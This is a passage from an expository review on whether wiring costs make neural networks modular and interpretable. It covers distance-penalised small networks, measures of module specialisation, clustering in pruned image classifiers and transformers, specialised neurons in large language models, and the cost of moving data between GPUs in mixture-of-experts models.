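In *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) applied the method to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a reward. Their agents had to reach a goal on a 4 × 4 grid while avoiding moving obstacles, do the same in a small three-dimensional grid, or go to the correct key out of two. Each network had two hidden layers of 32 neurons.

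Soligo and colleagues replaced the penalty of length times weight with a logarithmic one. L1 regularization penalizes two weights of 1 as much as one weight of 2. Ignoring distance, a penalty of log(1 + |weight|) gives a total of 1.39 for the two small weights and 1.10 for the single large one, so it favors concentrating the weight in fewer connections. They also swapped neurons during training, deleted the weakest weights afterwards, and then trained the network further without the penalty.

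The networks developed separate modules for horizontal and vertical movement. Inputs giving horizontal positions moved next to the outputs for left and right, and inputs giving vertical positions moved next to the outputs for up and down. In the task with two keys, both modules still used the input that identified the correct key, as any successful agent would have to.

At high penalties, the modules in the obstacle tasks became completely independent. The networks also relied more on the position of the goal and less on the obstacles, and the average reward fell moderately. The network that is easiest to read may therefore be one that has lost some of its ability to avoid collisions, which is a serious drawback for someone auditing an agent for safety.

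Soligo and colleagues did more than most to replace visual inspection with measurement. The standard search for a high Q worked badly on layered networks and often split a module in two, partly because each input connects to so many neurons. Their improved search also considers whether neurons in a module are active together, and it merges neighbouring modules if the combined module is more isolated or matches the activity better. They then tested what a module did by changing its weights and watching the agent's behaviour. Their work addresses the first two checks directly, but in a network small enough to draw on one page and on a task with natural axes.

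### Letting the neurons move

Long wires can also be useful because they delay signals. In *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning* (Mészáros, Knight and colleagues, 2025), the distance between two neurons determines how long a signal takes to travel between them, and training adjusts the positions along with the weights. A spiking network can use these delays to make pulses that started at different times arrive together, which helps it recognize sounds. Learning positions also takes fewer parameters than learning each delay separately. A network of 128 neurons has 16,384 possible delays, but only 256 coordinates in two dimensions.

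The networks learned to recognize spoken digits. After training, input channels for similar sound frequencies connected most strongly to neurons in similar places, even without a penalty on distance. Position can therefore reflect function for reasons unrelated to keeping connections short.

The distance penalty did affect modularity. Mészáros and colleagues compared L1 regularization with a version in which each weight's penalty was proportional to distance. They divided distances by their average so that neurons moving apart or together would not change the penalty's overall strength. With the distance penalty, modularity kept rising over the whole range of strengths they tried, while with plain L1 regularization it peaked partway through that range. At the strongest setting, removing all the recurrent connections from the spatial networks trained without the distance penalty did not reduce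 accuracy, so any modularity score for those connections would describe wiring that the network did not need.

### Scale and evidence

These networks are tiny by the standards of current AI, and most of the evidence for interpretability is indirect.

| Method | Hidden neurons in the main recurrent or agent networks | Evidence of modules | Evidence that people can understand them |
|---|---|---|---|
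| Brain-inspired modular training | 400 | Diagrams; positions compared with shuffled ones | Formulas written out for much smaller networks |
| Spatially embedded networks (Sheeran and colleagues) | 100 | Q and entropy | Distance partly predicts weights |
| Wiring economics (Zhang and colleagues) | 131 to 279 | Q and removal of modules | Uneven damage across activities |
| Agents on a grid (Soligo and colleagues) | 64 | Isolation and shared activity | Changes to weights alter behaviour |
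| Learned positions (Mészáros and colleagues) | 128 | Q | Positions reflect sound frequency |

None of these experiments tested whether knowing a network's modules helps people predict its behaviour, which is the benefit developers hope for. The formulas in *Seeing is Believing* would probably help, but in large part because those networks have only a handful of active neurons, so they do not show that people could understand a module with thousands.

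### Language models with maps

Two projects from 2025 gave language models a spatial layout but used a different kind of penalty. In *TopoLM*, Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues arranged each layer's units on a two-dimensional grid and trained the model both to predict the next token and to make nearby units respond alike. In *TopoNets*, Deb, Deb and Murty instead encouraged nearby units to have similar weights, in both image and language models. Their language models had about 125 million weights, which is small for language models but far more than the networks trained with a wiring cost had.

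Neither penalty is a wiring cost. A network can satisfy both without removing any connections, and a strong connection between distant units does not increase either penalty. A wiring cost also does not require neighbours to be alike, since two neurons with opposite roles may belong next to each other if they exchange a lot of information. A smooth map therefore gives no reason to expect high structural modularity.

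The maps can still help an analyst find units that respond to similar things. In TopoLM, units that responded more to nouns or to verbs formed clusters resembling those in recordings from human brains. A cluster is easier to find than units scattered among thousands, and it is an obvious target for ablation. But a cluster that responds to verbs may also have other functions, and other parts of the model may process verbs too. The penalty rewards neighbouring units for responding alike, so the clusters partly reflect the training objective. The connections between clusters also remain as dense as before, so finding the verb cluster does not narrow down where its inputs come from or where its outputs go.

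## When a cluster of connections does a job of its own

A distance penalty can raise Q, but a high Q does not mean that the groups in a network do separate jobs. In most of the experiments with distance penalties, wiring and behaviour developed together, so it is hard to tell how one depends on the other. Béna and Goodman avoided this problem by building the modules themselves, choosing how many connections ran between two groups of neurons. They then trained the network on a task with two obvious halves and measured whether each group handled only its own half.

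### Two digits and one bit

Each module has 25 densely connected neurons and receives an image of one handwritten digit. The network has to name one of the digits if both are odd or both are even, and the other digit otherwise. A modular solution needs only one bit to pass between the modules in each direction.

Béna and Goodman varied p, the fraction of all possible connections between the modules that actually exist. A module of n neurons has n² internal connections, and pn² connections lead from it to the other module. The share of connections inside modules is therefore 1/(1 + p). Because the modules are the same size, chance would put half of all connections inside them, so

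Q = 1/(1 + p) − 1/2 = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p))

| Fraction p | Connections in each direction between the modules | Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 625 | 0 |
| 0.5 | about 312 | 0.17 |
| 0.1 | about 62 | 0.41 |
| 0.01 | about 6 | 0.49 |
| 0.0016 | 1 | 0.498 |

A network with a Q of 0.41 is close to the maximum of 0.5, but it still has about 62 connections in each direction to carry a single bit.

### Measuring specialisation

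Béna and Goodman used three measures of specialisation on trained networks. In probing, they trained a separate small network to name each digit from one module's activity alone. If the module has specialised, the probe can name the module's own digit but not the other one. In ablation, they trained a readout to name the digits from both modules together, then blanked out one module and checked which digit the readout could no longer name. For the correlation measure, they compared a module's activity on pairs of inputs that shared only one digit. A specialised module's activity depends mostly on its own digit, so it stays similar when only the other digit changes.

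Each measure gives a module one score per digit, rescaled so that 0 means no link and 1 means a perfect link. Suppose a probe predicts a module's own digit correctly 95% of the time and the other digit 55% of the time, when guessing would be right 10% of the time. The rescaled scores are 0.94 and 0.50, a difference of 0.44. If the other module has the same scores with the digits swapped, the specialisation of the whole network is also 0.44, on a scale from 0 to 1.

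Specialisation was weak on all three measures even when Q was above 0.4, and it rose sharply only as Q approached 0.5. The rise looks sudden partly because Q hardly changes in this range. Reducing p from 0.1 to 0.01 removes nine tenths of the connections between the modules but raises Q by only 0.08. Someone who knew only a network's Q could easily miss the difference between modules that share nearly everything and modules that share very little.

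Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, had found much the same with modules of 100 neurons and partly different measures. On two of the measures, specialisation began to rise only when Q passed 0.49. The third measure was how many of the 5% of weights most useful for naming a digit were in each module. On that measure, specialisation rose from the start, but not substantially until Q reached about 0.4. A network with a Q of 0.35 could have almost no specialisation.

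The earlier experiment also exposed a weakness of probing. When the probe could read a whole module, it identified digits very well even if the module's recurrent weights were random and untrained, because the activity still contained so much information about the image. Béna and Goodman therefore made each module send its output through only five neurons, and probed those. Without this restriction, a successful probe may show only that information passes through a part, as with the decoding of choices from the mouse brain.

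### What makes modules specialise

The modules specialised more when the two halves of the task were less related. Specialisation fell when Béna and Goodman made the two digits equal more often, since knowing one digit then made it much easier to predict the other. It rose when they replaced the digits with letters and gave each module its own set.

Scarce resources also helped the modules specialise, but which resource mattered depended on the inputs. Specialisation depended mainly on the number of connections between the modules when each module saw only its own digit, and mainly on the number of neurons when both modules saw both digits. In the second case, the modules divided the work only when one module was too small to recognise both digits. This resembles Bullinaria's result that networks stopped sharing neurons between tasks when connections ran short.

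Specialisation also depended on how the network produced its answer. It was higher when both modules fed into a common output than when each module produced its own answer and the network used the one with higher confidence. In the second design, one module often determined every answer, which required information about both digits, while the other supplied context. This is a division of labour, but the measures count it as low specialisation because they only detect division by digit.

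### A module's job can change within one input

Béna and Goodman also measured specialisation at each time step while the network processed an input. With unchanging images and many connections between the modules, specialisation fell sharply as soon as the modules began to communicate, then stayed at the lower level. With images covered in changing noise, every step brought new information worth passing on, and specialisation kept falling.

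In another version, the digits emerged from noise at random times. While only one digit was visible, both modules specialised in it. When the second digit appeared, each module at first specialised in its own digit, but this specialisation then declined. A label such as "the module for the first digit" can therefore become wrong within a few steps. Specialisation changed faster in networks with more connections between the modules.

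*Unifying Dynamical Systems and Graph Theory to Mechanistically Understand Computation* (2026) suggests why structural modules may fail to specialise. Signals travel along paths of several connections, and structural modules become functional ones only if those paths also stay within the modules. A signal that enters a densely connected module through a single connection can reach nearly every neuron in it one step later. Q counts only direct connections, so it doesn't measure this spread.

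### How clustered ordinary networks are

Béna and Goodman put the modules in by hand, and an ordinary network may have none. Filan and colleagues looked for clusters in ordinary image classifiers, first in *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) and then in the 2021 paper that largely replaced it. Instead of Q, they used the normalised cut:

cut = Σ (connection weight leaving the cluster / all connection weight at the cluster's neurons)

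Dividing the sum by the number of clusters gives the average share of connection weight that leads out of a cluster. A lower cut means a more clustered network. In 2021, Filan and colleagues divided each network into 12 clusters and compared it with copies whose weights they had shuffled within each layer. They pruned some networks until 90% of the weights were zero. They also trained some with dropout, which switches off random neurons at each training step.

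| Network | Cut | Average cut of shuffled copies |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, handwritten digits | 10.02 | 10.17 |
| The same, pruned | 8.88 | 9.18 |
| The same, pruned, with dropout | 8.35 | 9.25 |
| Small convolutional network, handwritten digits | 10.69 | 10.67 |
| The same, pruned | 10.46 | 10.03 |
| VGG-16 (a larger convolutional network), photographs in 1,000 classes | 7.80 | 8.21 |
| ResNet-50 (also convolutional), the same photographs | 4.13 | 4.19 |

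The fully connected networks were reliably more clustered than their shuffled copies, but not by much. In the pruned networks without dropout, 74% of an average cluster's connection weight led outside the cluster, compared with 77% in the shuffled copies. The 2020 paper describes its trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". When the researchers divided each network into only two clusters, no pruned network was more clustered than all its shuffled copies.

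In the small convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image, pruning increased clustering by less than sparsity alone would have. Pruning lowered the cut from 10.69 to 10.46, but shuffled copies with the same number of zero weights had a cut of 10.03. ResNet-50 was more clustered than its shuffled copies, but by less than 2%.

The results for L1 regularization, which amounts to a wiring cost that ignores distance, are worse for the claim about wiring cost. After L1 training and pruning, the fully connected networks had a cut of 10.06 on handwritten digits, while their shuffled copies averaged 2.72. Some of this gap may be an artefact, because the cut can fall close to zero when a few small groups of neurons are disconnected from the rest. Filan and colleagues saw this in some other networks, and shuffling very sparse weights may well cause it too. Even so, 10.06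 is about the same as the cut of an ordinary network before pruning, so the penalty did not produce clusters here.

### What the clusters have to do with the task

Filan and colleagues trained fully connected networks on random images with random labels to find out where the clustering came from. With 60,000 images, the networks learned nothing, and after pruning they were no more clustered than their shuffled copies (an average cut of 9.34 against 9.33). With 3,000 images and no dropout, the networks memorised all the labels, and each was more clustered than its shuffled copies (an average cut of 8.75 against 9.15). So the clustering came from learning and not merely from pruning.

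This is a mixed result for interpretability. Networks that memorised random labels were about as clustered as those that learned to recognise digits, even though random labels have no sub-tasks for separate modules to handle. Clune and colleagues likewise raised Q on a task with no separable parts by penalising connections.

Other tests partly supported the idea that clusters follow the task. Filan and colleagues put two digits side by side and trained networks to give the last digit of their sum, which requires recognising each half separately. After pruning, the cut was 0.72 below that of the shuffled copies. When both halves showed the same digit and the network only had to name it, the difference was 0.11. With pictures of clothing, the two differences were much closer, at 0.41 and 0.35. Training on a mixture of digits and pictures of lines did not make networks more clustered than training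 on the lines alone.

In the 2020 paper, researchers also divided a network that classified clothing into 10 clusters and switched off the part of a cluster in one layer. Switching off some of these parts reduced accuracy more than switching off any of 100 random groups of the same size, although many parts were tiny or made little difference. The researchers measured only overall accuracy, so they learned which parts were important but not what those parts did. They warn that their paper provides almost no understanding of the modules' specific functions.

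### Pruned transformers

In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) applied the same cut measure to a vision transformer, which classifies images by treating small patches as tokens. Zhang measured modularity by how far the cut lay below that of shuffled copies. This gap was 0.27 in the original model, 0.54 with 70% of the weights removed and 1.03 with 90% removed. After further training, accuracy was 80.4% for the model with 70% removed and 61.5% for the one with 90% removed, compared with 83.7% for the original. By the standards of the earlier studies, pruning made the transformer much more modular.

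Zhang then tested whether the model's decisions had become simpler too. For each of 100 classes, such as American alligator, Zhang searched for a small set of internal activations that could reproduce the model's decisions about that class when all other activations were replaced with their averages. These sets, or circuits, contained 15.0% of the activations in the original model and 15.8% in both pruned versions. The core shared by nearly all classes made up 17.7% of an average circuit in the original, 18.4% at 70% sparsity and 19.7% at 90%. So the circuits did not get smaller or more separate as the weights became more modular.

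Another experiment indicates that the search found the real circuits, or at least much of what each class depended on. Zhang pruned the model without retraining it, then put back only the removed weights that lay inside a class's circuit. This undid 93% of the damage to the classes, while putting back the same number of weights elsewhere undid at most 42%.

These results concern pruning after training, when the model has already organised its computation with all its connections available. Zhang suggests that a model trained with sparse weights from the start might organise its computation differently. However, *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) reports that pushing a network towards clusters during training reduced accuracy without giving the clusters meaningful roles.

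### Specialised neurons without separate wiring

Large language models have specialised neurons even without a wiring-cost constraint. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) studied six models with 24 to 123 billion weights on 46 tasks. The tasks covered language, formal reasoning (such as arithmetic and code), reasoning about physical objects, and reasoning about people. For each task, the researchers wrote pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers and estimated how much each neuron contributed to the difference. They then compared the 0.1% of neurons that contributed most on each task.

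Two tasks from the same domain shared 12.9% of these neurons on average, compared with 3.0% for tasks from different domains. Replacing the neurons' activity with their activity on the altered problem lowered accuracy by 25.9% on other tasks in the same domain, but by only 2.5% on tasks in other domains. The separation was clearest for language, where the figures were 20.4% and less than 0.5%, and weaker for reasoning about people, at 7.9% and 2.0%.

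This is much stronger evidence than the wiring-cost networks provide on the second check, that removing a part harms its own job and little else. The first check, locating parts without knowing the answer, is only half met. Han and colleagues needed labelled tasks to find the neurons, but an algorithm then grouped the tasks by shared neurons and largely recovered the four domains. The third check, limited inputs and outputs, remains a problem because the neurons for different domains sit in the same middle and late layers and use the same residual stream, so they are not isolated from one another.

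Han and colleagues conclude that functional specialisation does not require the brain's pressure to save energy, because nothing in the training of these models penalises active neurons. By the same reasoning, wiring cost may help produce specialised parts, but it cannot be their only cause.

*Modularity in Transformers* (Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman, 2024), an earlier study of a smaller model, suggests some caution about patterns of shared neurons. The researchers chose neurons in the language model Mistral 7B that were especially active on one kind of text and switched them off. Removing the neurons for code reduced accuracy on code to 78% of its normal level, while accuracy on physics, chemistry and biology texts stayed at 96% or more. But removing the neurons for philosophy papers harmed predictions of European Parliament debates more than removing the neurons chosen for those debates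 did. The pattern of overlaps between kinds of text was also partly the same in a randomly initialized copy of the model, so some of the apparent organisation existed before any learning. This is a less likely explanation of Han and colleagues' results, because they did not find the division between kinds of reasoning in GPT-2, an older model that fails at their reasoning tasks.

Specialisation can also exist when no single neuron is specialised. Suppose one neuron's activity is A + B and another's is A − B, where A and B serve different functions. Removing either neuron harms both functions. But half the sum of the two activities is A and half the difference is B, so an experimenter can remove A alone by subtracting it from both neurons' activity. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, searched for such combinations in recurrent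 networks trained on 11 tasks. In one type of network, removing individual neurons gave a score of 0.00 for selective damage to two of the tasks. Removing combinations raised the score to 0.37 when the search could only rotate the activity, and to 0.47 when the search could also stretch the activity.

Saha and colleagues also separated grammar from meaning in language models of up to 1.5 billion weights, but there they tested which sentences produced similar activity and did not remove anything. In both cases, the experimenters had to know in advance which two functions they wanted to separate.

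Saha and colleagues point out that dedicated neurons keep wiring costs low, because the parts of a network that need a function only have to connect to the neurons that perform it. Ordinary artificial networks have no wiring cost, so they lack this pressure to line functions up with neurons. A wiring cost might therefore help interpretability mainly by moving existing functions onto separate neurons, where people can find them, and less by creating new specialised ones. *Seeing is Believing* gives a small example, the network for modular addition in which circles of numbers lined up with individual neurons.

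### From two modules to a large model

Béna and Goodman acknowledge two ways to read the simplicity of their experiment. If a high Q does not guarantee specialisation on a task designed to be divided in two, there is little reason to expect it to do so on messier tasks. But the task may also be so simple that the modules gain little by specialising. Only the first reading matters for the claim that structural modules do separate jobs, because one clear counterexample shows that they do not always do so.

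The level of Q at which specialisation appears is much less likely to carry over to larger networks, because Q depends on the fraction of connections that run between modules, not their number. When p is 0.01, Q is 0.49 for modules of any size, but two modules of 25 neurons have about 6 connections between them in each direction, two of 100 neurons have 100, and two of 10,000 neurons have a million. A million connections can carry far more than one bit, so large modules with the same Q might share much more information.

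Other differences favour specialisation in large models. A language model learns from legal texts, program code and recipes, which have less in common than two handwritten digits. It also stores more features than it has neurons, so neurons are scarce, and scarcity made the small modules specialise more. These differences may partly explain why Han and colleagues found clear specialisation in models whose designers had not divided them into modules.

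The small experiment also had the advantage that Béna and Goodman knew where the modules were, because they had built them. They measured specialisation only in those two groups of neurons, and they note that this could miss specialised functions spread over both. In a large model, an analyst first has to find the groups, and groups chosen because their neurons are tightly connected may not match how the model actually divides its functions. Low specialisation within those groups would then not show that the model has no specialised parts.

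## What moving data costs in large models

The mathematical definition of an artificial network includes no penalty for connections, but a large language model has to run on chips, where moving numbers can take longer than multiplying them. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), performance and efficiency increasingly depend on how close the data is to the arithmetic units, not on how fast those units are. If this hardware constraint made training favour local connections, large models would face something like the brain's wiring cost, even if no one assigned positions to their neurons.

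### Where the data goes

Large models mostly run on GPUs, processors that do many multiplications at once. A GPU keeps weights in memory stacked beside the processor and copies them onto the processor as needed. A large model needs more memory than one GPU has, so developers divide it among many GPUs, which must exchange intermediate results. Fast copper links connect a group of GPUs, typically 8 in a server or, in newer systems, 72 in a rack. Data going further usually travels over optical fibre.

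The table combines figures from *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, *RPU* (2026), *VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter* (Kohli and Teissier, 2026), and *Accelerating Frontier MoE Training with 3D Integrated Optics* (Bernadskiy, Carson and colleagues, 2025). A picojoule (pJ) is a trillionth of a joule.

| Where the data moves | Data per second for each GPU | Energy per bit |
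|---|---|---|
| Within the processor | Tens of terabytes | About 1% of a memory access |
| From the memory beside the processor | 5 to 8 terabytes | 3.4 pJ |
| Between GPUs in a linked group, over copper | More than 1.6 terabytes | About 5 pJ |
| Between groups, over fibre | 0.2 terabytes | 13.5 to 21 pJ |

Bernadskiy and colleagues work for Lightmatter, which sells optical links, and their energy figure for ordinary optical connections is the highest in the table. Kohli and Teissier's figure is a third lower, but by either estimate, sending a bit outside the group takes at least two and a half times as much energy as sending it within the group.

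The energy needed to move data rises mainly where the signal crosses a boundary, rather than steadily with distance. Inside a memory chip, it does rise with distance, by about 0.2 pJ per bit for each millimetre. But a copper link between GPUs uses 5 pJ, and Kohli and Teissier attribute about 3.5 pJ of that to getting the signal from the processor to the edge of its own circuit board. Once a signal is in a fibre, sending it another ten metres adds almost no energy.

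Copper cables work only up to about one metre at current data speeds, so GPUs linked by copper have to be packed close together. One Nvidia rack of 72 GPUs contains more than 5,000 copper cables totalling 3.2 km, which is less than the length of axon in a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex.

*The xPU-athalon* (2026) reports a much bigger jump in energy between chips. It found that sending data 161 mm across a Cerebras processor, which occupies a whole silicon wafer, took 34,454 times less energy per byte than sending it between two linked GPUs. This is hard to believe, because at 0.2 pJ per millimetre, 161 mm of wiring would use about 32 pJ per bit, more than any link in the table.

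Large transfers take longer between servers than within one, mostly because the connections between servers carry less data per second. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, timed 64-byte messages on the GPUs that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its model. A message took 3.3 microseconds within a server and 2.8 to 3.7 between servers, including the time the software needs to start the transfer. Large transfers ran at roughly 160 gigabytes per second within a server and 40 between servers.

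### Why scattered zeros save little

A brain with fewer axons needs less space, energy and material, but setting a weight to zero saves a GPU almost nothing, because GPUs multiply matrices in blocks. The GPU fetches a whole block of weights and multiplies it by the data for many tokens at once. A zero in the block takes up as much memory as any other number, and the GPU still multiplies by it.

Blocks are efficient because fetching data is slow compared with arithmetic. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, typical data-centre chips do about 300 operations in the time they take to fetch one byte. A chip does one multiplication and one addition per token with each two-byte weight, so it has to use each weight it fetches for about 300 tokens to keep its arithmetic units busy.

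A chip could skip a block of weights that are all zero, but scattered zeros almost never fill a block. If 90% of the weights are zero, distributed at random, the chance that a 16 × 16 block contains only zeros is 0.9²⁵⁶, or about two in a trillion. The chip could instead store only the nonzero weights, but it would also need their positions. With one byte per weight and two per position, this saves memory only if more than two thirds of the weights are zero, and the chip still has to gather data from irregular places. Some chips can skip zeros in a fixed pattern, such as two in every group of four weights, but not zeros in arbitrary places. This is one reason training networks with very sparse weights is inefficient.

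Training also doesn't favor shorter connections. A language model's loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token. The loss doesn't depend on where the weights are stored, so moving a neuron's weights to another server leaves it unchanged. The distance penalties multiplied the size of each weight by the length of its connection, but shrinking a weight doesn't reduce the amount of data the hardware moves, because a weight of 0.001 takes as many bits as a weight of 1.

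Mixture-of-experts (MoE) models save computation by leaving out whole experts. Each expert is a set of dense blocks, which suit GPUs, so routing sparsity is much more useful there than weight sparsity.

### How a mixture-of-experts layer works

An MoE layer replaces one MLP block with many experts and a router. For each token, the router multiplies the token's list of numbers, x, by a small matrix of learned weights to get a score r for every expert. A standard way to turn the scores into probabilities that add up to 1 is

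pᵢ = exp(rᵢ) / Σ exp(rⱼ)

The router then picks the k experts with the highest probabilities. Each of them processes the token, and the layer adds up their outputs:

output = Σ gᵢ × Eᵢ(x)

The sum covers only the chosen experts. Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and gᵢ is its weight, often the router's probability for that expert, rescaled so that the chosen experts' weights add up to 1. If the router picks two experts with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, their rescaled weights are 0.75 and 0.25. Some models also have a shared expert that processes every token.

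An expert learns nothing from tokens it doesn't receive. If a few experts get most of the tokens early in training, they improve fastest, so the router picks them even more, and the rest of the model goes to waste. Uneven routing also slows the hardware, because the other GPUs have to wait for the busiest one. The usual remedy is a load-balancing loss, which Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026), in *MoE Routing Testbed*, write as

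balance loss = N × Σ fᵢPᵢ

N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of tokens that go to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability the router gives it. With four experts and a router that picks one per token, the loss is 1 if each expert gets a quarter of the tokens and an average probability of a quarter. If one expert has 70% of both and the others have 10% each, the loss is 2.08. If one expert has 100% of both, the loss is 4.

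The formula includes P as well as f because f is a count and doesn't change smoothly with the weights. Gradient descent treats f as fixed and lowers P, most strongly for the busiest experts. Training adds a small multiple of this loss to the prediction loss, and often a term that keeps the router's scores from growing too large.

DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a different main method for balancing load across experts. The router adds a bonus to each expert's score when choosing experts, and training lowers the bonus for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones. A weak balance loss also prevents extreme imbalance within each sequence.

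### Experts on different servers

When the experts are on different GPUs, every MoE layer needs two exchanges of data. The first sends each token's numbers to the GPUs that hold its experts, and the second returns the results. Any GPU may have to send data to any other. Bernadskiy and colleagues cite a finding that these exchanges can take up 47% of the time a model needs to process its input, even with fast links. *Rethinking Network Topologies for Cost-Effective Mixture-of-Experts LLM Serving* (2026) reports that they account for more of the communication overhead than the other main exchange, in which GPUs add up partial results.

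DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion of them for each token. Each of its MoE layers has one shared expert and 256 others, and the router picks 8 of those 256 for each token. Zhao and colleagues describe how DeepSeek spread the 256 experts over 8 servers, with 32 on each server and 4 on each GPU.

Suppose the router picked 8 of the 256 experts at random. The chance that a particular server holds none of them is

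(224/256) × (223/255) × … × (217/249) ≈ 0.34

The chosen experts would therefore be spread over an average of 8 × (1 − 0.34), or about 5.3, servers. Sending a separate copy of the token to each expert would take up to 8 transfers between servers. DeepSeek instead sends one copy to each server that holds a chosen expert, and the faster links inside the server carry it to the experts there.

DeepSeek also limits each token to 4 servers. The router adds up the two highest expert scores on each server, keeps the 4 servers with the highest totals, and picks the 8 highest-scoring experts on those servers. Only about 17% of random choices of 8 experts would meet this limit, so it does restrict routing, although a trained router does not choose at random.

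The traffic between servers is still heavy. Zhao and colleagues estimate it for a GPU that handles 32 tokens at a time and sends a copy of each token, about 7,000 numbers long, to each of 9 experts. Each number takes one byte on the way out and two on the way back, so the GPU exchanges about 6 megabytes per layer. At 50 gigabytes per second, this takes 121 microseconds. The model has 61 layers and alternates between two batches, so that one can compute while the other communicates. The exchanges therefore limit it to about 67 tokens per second for each user. With the links in a 72-GPU rack, each exchange would take 6.7 microseconds and the limit would be about 1,200 tokens per second. These limits are theoretical, but they show that faster hardware could remove much of the reason for keeping a token's experts close together.

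### How newer designs handle the traffic

Li (2026), in *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*, surveys designs up to August 2026. Models have been using more experts. Kimi K2, for instance, has 384 and picks 8 for each token. Li finds that newer designs increasingly separate the choice of experts from where the experts are located. For example, a shortcut can give the experts data from an earlier point in the network, so the data travels while the GPUs compute something else. Software can also copy a busy expert to a second GPU or move it elsewhere without changing which experts any token uses. Less is known about the strongest closed models, because their developers publish little about their architecture.

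These methods reduce the delay without making the model's computation more local. An exchange that finishes while the GPUs are busy with other work uses energy but adds no time, so developers have less reason to avoid it.

Other methods cut the traffic after training. *Communication-Aware Placement and Pruning for Efficient Mixture-of-Experts Inference* (2026) removes some of the router's choices and can weight traffic between servers five times as heavily as traffic within one. Compared with equal weighting, this lowered the average number of servers per token from 1.89 to 1.83. The model became about 1% slower on a cluster with fast links but clearly faster on one with half the network speed. The experts were already trained, so this weighting could not influence what they learned to do.

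### How this differs from a brain's wiring cost

| | Brain | Small network with a distance penalty | Large MoE model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What costs something | Building, maintaining and using connections | The length of each connection times its weight | Fetching weights and sending token data between chips |
| Smallest useful saving | One connection | Part of one weight | A block of weights, or one copy of a token |
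| Effect of distance | Longer connections cost more | Cost is proportional to length | Cost jumps when data leaves a chip or a linked group |
| What responds to the cost | Evolution | Gradient descent | Mainly engineers |

A brain must maintain an axon even when it carries no signal. An idle expert still takes up memory, but it causes no traffic. Making the wiring inside an expert sparse or well organised also does not reduce data movement, so pressure to move less data does not favour dividing an expert into modules. If that pressure produces modules at all, they are likely to be whole experts or groups of experts.

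The last row matters most for the claim that costs produce modules, because a cost can shape a network only if the process that changes the network responds to it. DeepSeek's limit of 4 servers comes closest to meeting this condition, since it applies during training. Experts on the same server are easier to use together, so the router might learn to combine them, and each server's 32 experts might come to do related work. But this pressure is weak, because training doesn't reward the router for using one server instead of four, the limit treats all servers as equally far apart, and DeepSeek grouped the experts before training them. Zhao and colleagues present the limit as a way to save traffic and do not test whether it organised the experts.

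Earlier DeepSeek models also had loss terms for communication. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describes them as similar to the load-balancing loss but applied to whole devices and the traffic between them. They reward even traffic regardless of distance, so a model that sends every token to a distant device can still have a low loss if all the devices are equally busy.

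*Mixture-of-Experts under Finite-Rate Gating* (2026), a theoretical paper, does include a limit on communication in the learning objective, restricting how much information about the input the router's choice of experts can carry. But in a model like DeepSeek-V3, that choice is a small part of what an expert receives. There are about 4 × 10¹⁴ ways to pick 8 of 256 experts, so the choice carries at most 49 bits, while each copy of the token contains about 56,000 bits. In Béna and Goodman's experiment, the modules needed to exchange only one bit. An expert has few inputs only in the sense that few tokens reach it, which doesn't satisfy the third check, that a part works through a small, known set of inputs and outputs.

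### Why balancing can scatter a subject over many experts

The load-balancing loss depends on which tokens the training program counts together. Many programs count only the tokens on one GPU at a time, and Falke and colleagues point out that these tokens often come from a single sequence. A sequence from one document usually has one subject, so balancing its tokens spreads that subject over all the experts.

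Suppose a router divides 32 experts among eight subjects, four to each, and sends every token to the four experts on its subject. In a document about chemistry, the four chemistry experts each get a quarter of the traffic and the other 28 get none. The balance loss is 32 × 4 × (1/4 × 1/4) = 8, compared with 1 for perfectly even routing. If the program counts eight documents together, one on each subject, the same router gives every expert 1/32 of the traffic and the loss falls to 1.

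Falke and colleagues tested this with small models with 32 experts, trained on Wikipedia articles in eight languages with different scripts. They measured to what extent each expert's tokens came from a single language. When they balanced expert use one sequence at a time, weakening the balance loss made the experts more specialised but left more of them underused. Balancing over more sequences eased this trade-off. The number of sequences mattered much more than the choice among four balancing methods.

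They also trained models with 9.6 billion weights on an ordinary mixture of text. Expert use was about equally even in all of these models, but those balanced over only 4 sequences predicted text less well than those balanced over 64, especially mathematics and scientific papers. This fits the idea that balancing over few sequences prevents useful specialisation, although the researchers could not measure specialisation directly in these models because the text had no clearly separate domains. DeepSeek-AI found a similar but small effect in a model with a billion weights, where the prediction loss was 2.258 when balancing over single sequences and 2.253 when balancing over whole batches.

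Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) argue in *RouterInterp* that narrow balancing also mixes unrelated subjects within each expert. If every document has to use every expert, each expert gets some tokens from chemistry, some from law and some from cooking. The argument is theoretical, and other pressures also affect what experts specialise in.

Limits on how many tokens an expert may accept make the problem worse. Some systems set these limits to protect the hardware from overload, and let the excess tokens skip the experts. When Falke and colleagues added such a limit, the experts became less specialised, and tighter limits had a stronger effect. With a limit in place, the model predicted best when balancing was strong and applied over few sequences, because otherwise many tokens skipped the experts.

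Narrow balancing is partly a way to limit data movement. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) explain in *EMO* that counting tokens separately on each GPU reduces communication and simplifies training. Here, reducing communication discourages specialised experts, which is the opposite of what the wiring-cost claim predicts. Counting over many documents avoids most of the conflict but requires the GPUs to share their counts.

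## Transformers with almost all weights set to zero

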